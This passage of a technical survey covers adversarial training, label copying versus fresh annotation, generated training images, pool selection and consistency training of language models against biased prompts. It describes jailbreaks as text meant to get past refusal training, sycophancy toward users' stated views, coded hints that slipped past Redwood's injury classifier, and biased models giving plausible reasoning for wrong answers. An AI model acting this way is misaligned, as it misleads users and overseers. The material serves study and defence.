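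Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changes of 25 out of 255 per pixel reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10 photographs. The usual training limit is 8, so most pairs within it are probably equivalent. But a cautious limit doesn't remove the problem entirely. On MNIST, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the larger alterations. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended one.

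### Rewritten sentences

Text has no ε to set, so somebody has to decide whether a rewrite keeps the answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, generated paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese or French and back, and kept those that changed a model's prediction. They also looked for simple replacement rules that changed predictions on many sentences. Changing "color" to "colour" turned 2.2% of a model's correct answers to questions about pictures into wrong ones, and adding a second question mark did the same to 3% of a reading-comprehension model's answers.

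At least ten online workers rated how close each individual paraphrase was to the original in meaning, from 1 to 5, and a paraphrase passed if its median rating was 4 or more. For questions about pictures, the program's best paraphrase both fooled the model and passed this check in 36% of 300 comparisons. The rate was 34% when people wrote their own paraphrases and 45% when they chose from the program's five best suggestions. The failures include cases where nobody found a paraphrase that fooled the model, so these figures don't show how often paraphrases changed the meaning.

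Experts checked 20 rewrite rules per task, all of which had passed an automatic filter intended to ensure that at least 90% of rewrites kept their meaning. On average, they accepted 17.3 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of those for questions about pictures. The picture-question rules used grammatical categories, such as "any noun", more often. This makes a rule harder to judge, so some of the rejected rules may have been sound.

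Whether a rule is valid also depends on the task. Changing "is" to "was" alters the meaning of a sentence, but rarely alters whether a film review is positive. That rule changed 4% of a review classifier's correct predictions.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted to the training data, kept the original labels, and retrained both models. On rewritten versions of examples the models had originally got right, error fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. Error on ordinary validation examples hardly changed. Copying labels took little human effort here because one human decision about a rule covered every sentence it applied to.

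In 2020, Ribeiro and others published CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes invariance tests. The tester writes an alteration that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as swapping one city's name for another in a complaint about an airline, and counts how often the prediction changes. The test needs no labels, but it relies on the tester's judgement that the alteration is harmless. It gives no estimate of how often that judgement is wrong unless somebody checks the resulting pairs.

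Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the same year, are designed to expose excessive invariance. Experts make small changes to test examples, typically changing the correct answer, and give each edited example its own label, so they don't need to assume or check that it is equivalent to the original. A model passes only if it gets every version right, so it can't pass by ignoring edits that change the answer. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

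### Adversarial stories with human labels

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid people to write adversarial text and to label it. Their team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a story generator that never produces text in which a character is injured. A language model proposes a sentence to continue a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier rejects the sentence if it seems to introduce or worsen an injury. Accepting a sentence that does so is a more serious error than rejecting a harmless one.

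The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each an excerpt with a continuation, based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets that they considered injurious but to which the classifier gave an injury probability below 5%.
- **By paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded those snippets, and the team kept 12,514 versions that the classifier still accepted.
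- **With a tool.** Contractors edited injurious snippets with software that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. This produced 4,904 more.

Labellers, who didn't know where a snippet came from, then answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to whether the continuation contained an injury. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, on the most natural reading of the text. Most training snippets (89%) got one label. Each test snippet got two, and a third person settled any disagreement. For training, "Unsure" counted as injurious, because letting an injury through was the worse mistake.

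The contractors using the tool started with injurious snippets and were told to keep them injurious, but labellers answered a clear "Yes" for only 62% of the rewrites in the training set. Many rewrites had become ambiguous, since hinting at an injury is an easy way to get it past a classifier. In one, a character promises to send a text about the weather as code for having wounded a man, and the continuation is a text that forecasts snow.

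Paraphrasing lost even more injuries. Labellers considered 46% of the handwritten snippets injurious but only 21% of the paraphrases, although GPT-3 had instructions to preserve any injury. If every handwritten snippet had the same number of paraphrases, copying its label to them would have mislabelled at least a quarter of the paraphrases. Part of the drop probably came from keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless, because some of them really were harmless.

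Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. In the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report the average time that a contractor needed to find a successful example:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Every version of the classifier was trained on the same number of snippets, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. But on 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, each version missed two or three injuries, with or without adversarial training. Most of that reliability came from a strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence with an injury probability above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This was practical because the generator could try again, and raters found the accepted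 sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones.

In the team's follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that the result fell well short of the original aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. The classifier still made blatant errors. In about 40 minutes, a team member constructed a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once, and the classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%.

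The classifier also hadn't learned much from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in 67% of them. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs of the contractors' edits. He suggested retraining after every small batch, so that contractors couldn't keep reusing one trick, and rewarding them for blatant injuries instead of borderline ones. The study is therefore good evidence about labelling adversarial text, but it only weakly supports the claim that training on such text makes a classifier reliable.

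### What to ask the annotator

An annotator can label one member of a pair and have the label copied to the other, as in adversarial training on images. Annotators can also label each member without seeing the other, as Tramèr and colleagues had people do with altered digits. Or they can first say whether the two should get the same answer, as when Ribeiro and colleagues asked about equivalence.

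Take a pair consisting of an original and an altered copy, in a task with two classes. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the pair isn't equivalent, and that annotators answer any question wrongly 5% of the time, independently of each other. The expected results are:

| Design | Judgements | Original mislabelled | Altered copy mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the original and copy the label | 1 | 5% | 23% |
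| Label both blind | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| Ask about equivalence, then label one member if "yes" or both if "no" | 2.23 | 5% | 5.9% |

Of the 23%, 4 points come from equivalent pairs, where the copied label is wrong when the annotator was wrong (0.8 × 5%). The other 19 points come from pairs that are not equivalent, where the copied label is wrong when the annotator was right (0.2 × 95%).

Blind labelling avoids the second part, but two different labels don't prove that the pair isn't equivalent. In this example the labels differ 26% of the time, and in about three out of ten of those cases the pair is equivalent and one annotator made a mistake. A third judgement is worthwhile when the labels differ, especially if the pair is meant to show that the model is inconsistent.

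If every question takes the same effort, asking about equivalence first takes more effort overall than blind labelling and is slightly less accurate. It takes less overall when a comparison needs less than 77% of the effort of a label, as it surely would for a scan that takes a radiologist an hour to outline. The equivalence judgement is also enough by itself for a consistency loss, which needs no class label. With one judgement per pair, keeping only the pairs that get a "yes" reduces the share that aren't equivalent from 20% to 1.3%. The question has to be whether both inputs have the same correct answer, because someone asked whether two reviews mean the same thing might reject the change from "is" to "was".

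The assumed error rate of 5% is realistic for difficult text. In the appendix to their preprint, Ziegler and colleagues report that two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial snippets, compared with 0.391% of ordinary ones. If their mistakes are independent, 10.2% implies that each labeller has an error rate of about 5.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because if one labeller misses an indirect hint, the other is likely to miss it too. Some snippets may have no correct label.

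Comparing 10.2% with 0.391% also exaggerates how unusual adversarial text is. Only 2.4% of the ordinary snippets were injurious, and most of the rest were presumably easy to label. The number of disagreements (391) was about 16% of the number of injurious snippets (2,447), so ordinary snippets near the boundary may be about as hard to label as adversarial ones.

The risk of copying labels depends mainly on how the pairs were chosen. In the invented pool of 10,000 pairs, 2% are not equivalent, and copying labels on randomly chosen pairs would mislabel 6.8% of the altered copies. That is close to the 5% that blind labelling would mislabel, and copying costs half as much. Among the pairs where the model's predictions for the original and the altered copy differ, copying would mislabel 29% of the altered copies.

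## 2020–2026: larger, generated and selected pools of images

Most later work on robust image classifiers used no annotators and instead enlarged the pool of images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 web images, ten times the number of labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set. By 2024, researchers were training on hundreds of millions of images, nearly all from generative models. Others tried to get the same robustness from fewer images.

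### From scraped to generated images

Part of the progress came from larger networks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 267 million parameters on the labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, and it reached 57.14% robust accuracy under the AutoAttack suite. Robust self-training with the scraped pool achieves about the same accuracy with a network one-seventh as large. Ghosh and colleagues measured the smaller network's robust accuracy at 58.6% under AutoAttack, whereas Carmon and colleagues had found 62.5% with weaker attacks.

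In 2021, generated images began to replace scraped ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) added a million generated images to the labelled ones and reached 64.20% with a network of 267 million parameters. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million and reached 66.11%. In early 2023, the best result with scraped images on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was only slightly higher at 66.58%.

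The generated images came from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real image *x*₀ with Gaussian noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\text{noise}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises, so a high *t* gives almost pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and *t*. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

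In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues but switched to a newer diffusion model. The large network's robust accuracy rose to 65.54% with a million images, and to 70.69% with 50 million images and longer training.

They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. The new model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the old one. When they cut the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5, FID rose to 35.5 and the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell from 63.35% to 57.78%, which was still higher than the 54.37% it reached without generated images.

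A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier can still help, partly because the extra images reduce overfitting. Without them, the smaller network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% and fell to 45.29% by the end of training. With 500,000 generated images it reached 62.8% and didn't fall. Increasing the pool from one million to 50 million images added only 1.2 points, but a 400-epoch run draws only about 14 million generated images (35,000 per epoch), so it couldn't have used most of the largest pool. A longer run with 20 million images and larger batches reached 67.3%.

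Generated images can also carry information from images that are not in the classifier's training set. On TinyImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. Images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone raised it to 23.40%, and images from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

### Where a generated image gets its label

The diffusion models of 2021 were unconditional, meaning they generated images without being given a class. The images had no labels, so a classifier trained without adversarial examples assigned pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training.

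Wang and colleagues instead used a class-conditional model, which is trained with each photograph's class as an extra input. The user requests a class, such as "horse", and that class becomes the generated image's label. This avoids the need for a classifier to label the image, but the label is wrong if the model generates something else. For each set of one million CIFAR images, Wang and colleagues therefore generated five million, scored them with a classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth in each class.

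Training on a million images from a conditional model gave a robust accuracy of 63.35%, compared with 62.45% for an unconditional model. The conditional images also had a slightly better FID, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because conditional images made in only ten steps had a worse FID than the best unconditional ones (2.48 compared with 1.96) and still gave 62.81%. More accurate labels are another plausible reason for the difference.

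Conditional generation makes it hard to say whether the extra data are labelled. Nobody labels the new images, but the generator can produce a horse on request only because people labelled the horses in its training set. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of pool depend on the same 50,000 human labels. A classifier trained on those labels pseudo-labels the unconditional images, and a generator trained on them produces the conditional images. With the ImageNet generator, the classifier also benefits from human labels outside its own training set. These results show that robustness doesn't need a new human label for every image, but they don't show how robust a classifier can be with few labels.

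### What more data and compute can buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. Their best model set a record of 73.71% when they published it. The CIFAR-10 results, all under AutoAttack with changes of at most 8 out of 255 per pixel, are:

| Training | Extra images | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
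|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | None | 267 million | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 scraped | 37 million | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million generated | 267 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million generated | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
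| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The parameter counts of 37 and 365 million are estimates from networks of similar shape. The four networks with 267 million parameters differ in training time as well as data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

To separate these factors, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss from the number of parameters *N*, the number of training images *D* and the FID:

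$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{s}$$

The other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become. Only better images can reduce it, to a minimum of *E*. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated images not used in the fit.

The law shows how to divide a computing budget between network size and number of images. With good images, ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler version of the analysis favours a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because adding poor images helps less. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third its size reached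 71.59% with the same training computation. Another model, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, although its generator had learned from real ones.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and generated images as good as real ones. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Training the record model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates across almost nine factors of ten, and the formula describes only one family of networks trained with one method. Still, it suggests that the same method is unlikely to get far beyond 74% just by adding data.

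Diffusion models might be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains when a classifier that uses a diffusion model's images is also trained to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's.

### How people do on the same images

The limit near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula, or from altered images that no longer match their labels. To find out, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 altered test images that the record model got wrong. On average, they agreed with the original label on about 64% of them. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

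The team counted an altered image as valid if one person chose the original label with high confidence, or if at least two of four classifiers (the three people and the language model GPT-4) chose it. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack seemed to have made the image look like another class. In the rest, no object was clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and people's is estimated at 96.46%.

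A perturbation limit of 8 out of 255 doesn't always preserve the label on CIFAR-10, though it did for at least most of the test images. Attacks on a robust network may be especially likely to change what an image shows, because small meaningless changes no longer fool it. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images.

The human figure of 90.46% needs caution because only three people took part, all from the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure human accuracy under attacks designed to fool people. The team checked only images that the network got wrong, so discarding the invalid ones could only raise the network's score. There may be other images whose labels no longer fit among the 7,371 it got right.

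### Choosing images near the decision boundary

Large pools of images make training slower. Ghosh and colleagues found that adversarial training on one graphics processor took 10.7 hours with the labelled CIFAR-10 images, 28.5 hours with 500,000 scraped images and 57.1 hours with a million generated ones. The larger pools took longer because the network needed more epochs to reach its best robust accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of the extra images while using only a tenth or a fifth of them.

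Ghosh and colleagues expected images near the decision boundary to be the most useful, because a small change can push an image there across the boundary. An attack could find such images, but they rejected this approach because it takes several gradient steps per image. Judging by their training times, attacking a million images once would take just under three hours, compared with about one hour for the method they chose. Three hours is still short next to the 40 hours that selection saves, so computing time alone is a weak reason to reject the attack.

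A better reason is that the model available for scoring has had only ordinary training. Such models have almost no robust accuracy, so a full-strength attack would change nearly every prediction and hardly distinguish between images. Telling them apart would require estimating each image's distance to the decision boundary, as DFAL does.

Their most successful method uses clustering instead:

1. Pseudo-label the pool with an ordinarily trained classifier.
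2. For each pool image, record the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image's features.
3. Use k-means to divide these lists into clusters. This standard algorithm chooses cluster centres so that the total squared distance from each list to its nearest centre is small.
4. Compute the distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest centres, and rank the images by *d*₂ − *d*₁, lowest first.
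5. Take part of the selection from the top of this ranking and the rest at random from the remaining images, then train adversarially on the selection and the labelled images.

An image at distances 4.0 and 4.1 from two cluster centres scores 0.1 and ranks near the top, while one at distances 2.0 and 6.0 scores 4.0. An image that scores zero is equally far from both centres, on the flat border between their clusters. The classifier's last layer also separates classes by flat borders in this space. If the clusters roughly match the classes, the two kinds of border should be close together, which may be why the method works. Ranking images by the classifier's confidence is simpler, but networks are often overconfident, and the least confident predictions include outliers that belong to no class.

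The random images are included to prevent overfitting to the boundary. Robust accuracy was highest when the share of selected images from near the boundary was 40% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on SVHN. This fits the earlier finding that selecting only unusual images for annotation lowered robust accuracy.

The results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were:

| Pool images used | Scraped pool | Hours | Generated pool | Hours |
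|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 20% at random | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 20%, partly by low confidence | 54.5% | 14.7 | 55.0% | 15.2 |
| 20%, partly by clustering | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
| All, stopped after 100 epochs | 57.6% | 14.3 | 55.9% | 14.3 |
| All, full training | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |

On SVHN, a tenth of the scraped images, selected by clustering, worked almost as well as the whole pool (75.2% compared with 75.3%). A random tenth gave 73.0%. Overall, Ghosh and colleagues report needing 5 to 10 times less extra data and 3 to 4 times less total runtime.

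The results support the saving in data well, but the time saved depends on the pool. Training was about four times as fast with generated images but only about twice as fast with scraped ones. In the same time, training on the whole scraped pool for CIFAR-10 and stopping early did almost as well (57.6% compared with 57.8%). The whole pool also did better with another learning-rate schedule, reaching 59.8% with scraped images and 59.9% with generated ones. Accuracy with a fifth of the pool is 2 to 3 points lower than that.

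Selection still requires generating the whole pool first, which took 3.9 hours for a million images and would take 16 days for 100 million. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also trained the diffusion model to produce images with a small *d*₂ − *d*₁, by adding this difference to its loss. They mixed these with images from the unmodified model. With 200,000 generated images, robust accuracy was 57.4%, and the total time including generation fell from 61.0 hours to 15.7. Too much of this training made the images hard to recognise. An image between a cat and a dog may have no correct label, so pushing a generator towards the boundary risks producing invalid images like those Bartoldson and colleagues found.

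They also tested the clustering method on chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images and a separate pool of 5,910. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the pool, 56% with a selected tenth and 58% with all of it. The test set contained only about 170 images, so the three-point gain from selection amounts to about five X-rays.

### Very few labels

In all these CIFAR-10 results, 50,000 labelled images were available. Ghosh and colleagues also tried far fewer, with 50,000 selected web images as the pool. One pseudo-labelling model learned from the labelled images and a small part of the pool. The other was CLIP, a large model already trained on internet images and their accompanying text. These are the robust accuracies under a gradient attack:

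| Labelled images | Pseudo-labels from the smaller model | Pseudo-labels from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| 5,000 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 58.2% | 57.4% |

When Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to produce the pseudo-labels, robust accuracy fell by 17 points as the number of labelled images shrank, even though CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 86.8%. They conclude that the quality of the pseudo-labelling model matters a great deal, but worse pseudo-labels can't explain this fall, which suggests another cause.

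The experiment did change the number of real CIFAR-10 images in training, because it discarded the other training images instead of moving them to the pool without their labels. Uesato and colleagues, who did move 32,000 of them to the pool, reached 54.1% with only 4,000 labels. The two experiments used different networks and training procedures, but the gap suggests that having images from the right source matters more than having their labels. Someone with few labels should therefore keep every relevant image in the pool.

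With CLIP, researchers can pseudo-label a pool of images using very few labels for the task itself, but CLIP is another indirect source of human information because people wrote much of the text it learned from.

### Pools with images of other classes

Two studies from 2026 examine how stray inputs, which belong to none of the classes, affect semi-supervised learning. In both, "robustness" means stable accuracy on unaltered test inputs as the share of stray inputs grows, and neither study measures accuracy under attack.

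Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, filter the pool before training. They train a model on the labelled inputs and compute the entropy of its prediction for each input in the pool. Relevant inputs tend to have low entropy, and unrelated ones high entropy. The method estimates the density $\hat p(u)$ of the entropy values *u* and compares it with a flat density over the whole possible range, from 0 to ln *k* for *k* classes. The cut-off is the lowest entropy at which the estimated density falls to the flat one:

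$$u^*=\min\{u:\ \hat p(u)=1/\ln k\ \text{and}\ \hat p\ \text{is not rising at}\ u\}$$

Everything above *u*\* is discarded. For 100 classes, the range ends at about 4.6 and the flat density is 0.22.

On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, the filter raised the average accuracy of all six learning methods tested by 0.5 to 2.7 points, whether the stray images came from TinyImageNet or SVHN (house numbers). With 200 labels the results were mixed. When the stray images came from TinyImageNet, the filter raised the accuracy of virtual adversarial training from 61.8% to 71.5%. A model trained on the labelled images alone reached 64.7%. But FixMatch, UDA and a third method that screens out unconfident predictions did slightly worse with the filter when the stray images came from SVHN. On restaurant and business reviews, the filter changed accuracy by less than one point.

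This filter discards the uncertain inputs that a search near the decision boundary would select. The better approach depends on the pool. Ghosh and colleagues' web images had already passed the classifier that Carmon and colleagues used to remove irrelevant ones, so an uncertain image was more likely to be a difficult cat or dog, whereas in an unfiltered pool it is more likely to be irrelevant. Removing irrelevant inputs before looking for borderline ones therefore seems sensible, though neither study tested this order.

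Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, look for damage that test accuracy might hide. They trained four methods on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and added stray images until these made up half the pool. Images similar to those in CIFAR-10 did the most harm. With CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 62.5% for FixMatch and from 79.2% to 64.3% for FlexMatch, a variant with a separate threshold for each class. With house numbers, FixMatch lost less than one percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

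They argue that the house numbers still harmed the model, because its predictions on the pool became concentrated in a few classes. Their index compares the average predicted probability $\bar p_c$ of each class *c* with an even split over *K* classes:

$$\text{CCI}=\sum_{c}\bar p_c\,\ln(K\bar p_c)$$

The index rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for FixMatch, but the average includes the house numbers. A network that spread its predictions for the real CIFAR-10 images evenly over the ten classes and put every house number in the same class would have an index of 0.63, even if it classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly. A high index is therefore a useful warning that a pool contains many stray inputs, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse at its task.

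The 2019 tests remain more relevant to adversarial training because they measured robust accuracy directly. Class-conditional generation avoids most stray images, but only for classes the generator has learned.

Anyone can also deliberately contaminate a pool scraped from the web by posting images or text there, and these planted inputs can corrupt a model that pseudo-labels and trains on them. Entropy filters and confidence thresholds are weak protection because they remove inputs on which a model is uncertain, and the model may be confident about a planted input. USE and C-Score were tested on stray inputs from ordinary datasets and on noise, so the tests don't show how well they handle deliberate attacks. Generating the pool instead of scraping it helps only if the generator's training data are trustworthy.

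## 2020–2026: language models and equivalent prompts

Adversarial training was first applied to language models in much the same way as to images. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. An algorithm can change these numbers slightly, as it can with pixels. *SMART* (2019) used this in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general language model to a task. Its consistency loss penalises the model if a small adversarial change to the embeddings alters its prediction, much as in virtual adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) extended the idea to pre-training, the much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. Both methods raised accuracy on many ordinary language benchmarks, and adversarial pre-training also improved robustness.

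Chatbot users can't edit the model's embeddings, but they can add text to a prompt. The later work therefore uses a different perturbation set, which consists of a clean prompt and versions of it wrapped in added text.

The added text may be the user's own opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that agree with the user's stated views. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a failure of invariance that is hard to see in a single conversation. Each answer may look coherent, so the fault shows only when somebody compares the answers given with and without the opinion. The added text may also be a jailbreak, which is text placed around a harmful request and meant to get past the model's training to refuse.

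### The clean answer as the target

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest method, known as BCT:

1. Give the model a clean question and record its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add text to the question that favours one answer, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the wrapped question.

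If the recorded response consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Take the earlier 2+2 question, where B is right and the wrapped prompt begins "I like answer A". Suppose the model answers with a single letter and gives B a probability of 95% on the clean prompt but only 40% on the wrapped one. Chua and colleagues draw the recorded response at random from the model's probabilities on the clean prompt, so it will probably be B. In that case the loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, and it falls to 0.05 once the model gives B a probability of 95% on the wrapped prompt too. But one time in twenty the recorded response would be A, and the training would teach the wrong answer.

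BCT is a kind of self-training in which the pseudo-label is a whole response. It takes the target from the less altered version of the input, as UDA and FixMatch do, but it computes all the targets before training starts and has no confidence threshold. It also uses no human labels, so the trained model's answers can only be as good as the original model's answers to clean prompts.

Pres and colleagues point out that consistency objectives generally need a second loss to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that answers "B" to everything. BCT rules these out mainly through its recorded responses, which a constant answer wouldn't match. Chua and colleagues also made half of the training samples ordinary instructions, with responses from the same model, to preserve its general abilities.

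BCT lacks the inner maximisation of adversarial training. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version, and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. Training minimises the average loss over these wordings but does not search for the one that would most mislead the current model, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case.

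### Which other cues lose their influence

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo, using only suggested answers as the added text. They then tested it on other sets of questions and on eight unfamiliar biases. They measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it than when it didn't. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on clean prompts and its own clean responses. The results include these, in percentage points:

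| Bias | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options is swapped | 51 | 48 | 49 |
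| Average of the eight unfamiliar biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

(For "Are you sure?" and swapped options, the figures are the share of answers that changed.)

BCT reduced the effect of suggested answers by 86% and that of the unfamiliar biases by an average of 37%. The control achieved 28% and 12%, so part of the benefit came from fine-tuning on the model's own responses without any wrapped prompts. When BCT used only one wording of the suggestion, the average reduction on unfamiliar biases fell to 20%.

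Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) made no difference when two answer options were swapped, a change that adds no text the model could learn to ignore. It also did little against arguments for a wrong answer, possibly because the model copies flawed steps from them instead of just being drawn to the wrong answer's letter.

BCT also made GPT-3.5-Turbo less likely to give logically coherent reasoning for a wrong answer that the prompt favoured, an error that human reviewers would find hard to catch. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the share of such responses fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

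### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to process the wrapped prompt the same way it processes the clean one, before it writes anything. At every layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream activations, for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to the numbers in it.

They first tested activation patching, which involves no training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean MMLU question and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the wrapped version and overwrote the activations with the saved ones at every layer and every position in the prompt. The patched model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. The remaining failures could be ordinary factual mistakes, or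 they could occur because patching stops once the model starts writing its response, when it can still read the suggestion.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, tries to build this effect into the model's parameters. Write *h*(*p*) for the activations at one layer and token of a prompt *p*. The loss is the average, over layers *l* and matching tokens *t*, of

$$\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

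Here θ are the current parameters and θ_init the parameters before training. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the clean activations as constants, so training can only move the wrapped activations towards them. If training could move both sets of activations, the model could lower the loss by making its activations similar for every prompt.

The two prompts have different lengths, so Irpan and colleagues had to choose which tokens to compare. When they trained on all positions, the model's behaviour diverged. They therefore compare only the matching suffix, the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. In the 2+2 example, this is the entire question with its two options. The activations for these tokens still differ between the prompts because they also depend on earlier tokens, which in the wrapped prompt include "I like answer A". If two of the activations for the token "B" are 1.0 and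 −0.5 in the clean prompt and 0.6 and 0.1 in the wrapped one, they contribute 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to the squared distance.

ACT never trains on a response, so its loss does not include the correct answer, B. It relies on the model reaching the right answer from the clean activations. It is weakest when text is added at the end of a prompt, because the matching suffix may then contain only the closing tokens, which leaves much less to train on.

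### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues compared both methods on four Gemma models and on the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. They included two baselines. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the clean response relative to the response that the model currently gives to the wrapped prompt. "Old responses" means ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had produced for Chua and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is how often the model avoids the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions:

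| Model | Before | Old responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
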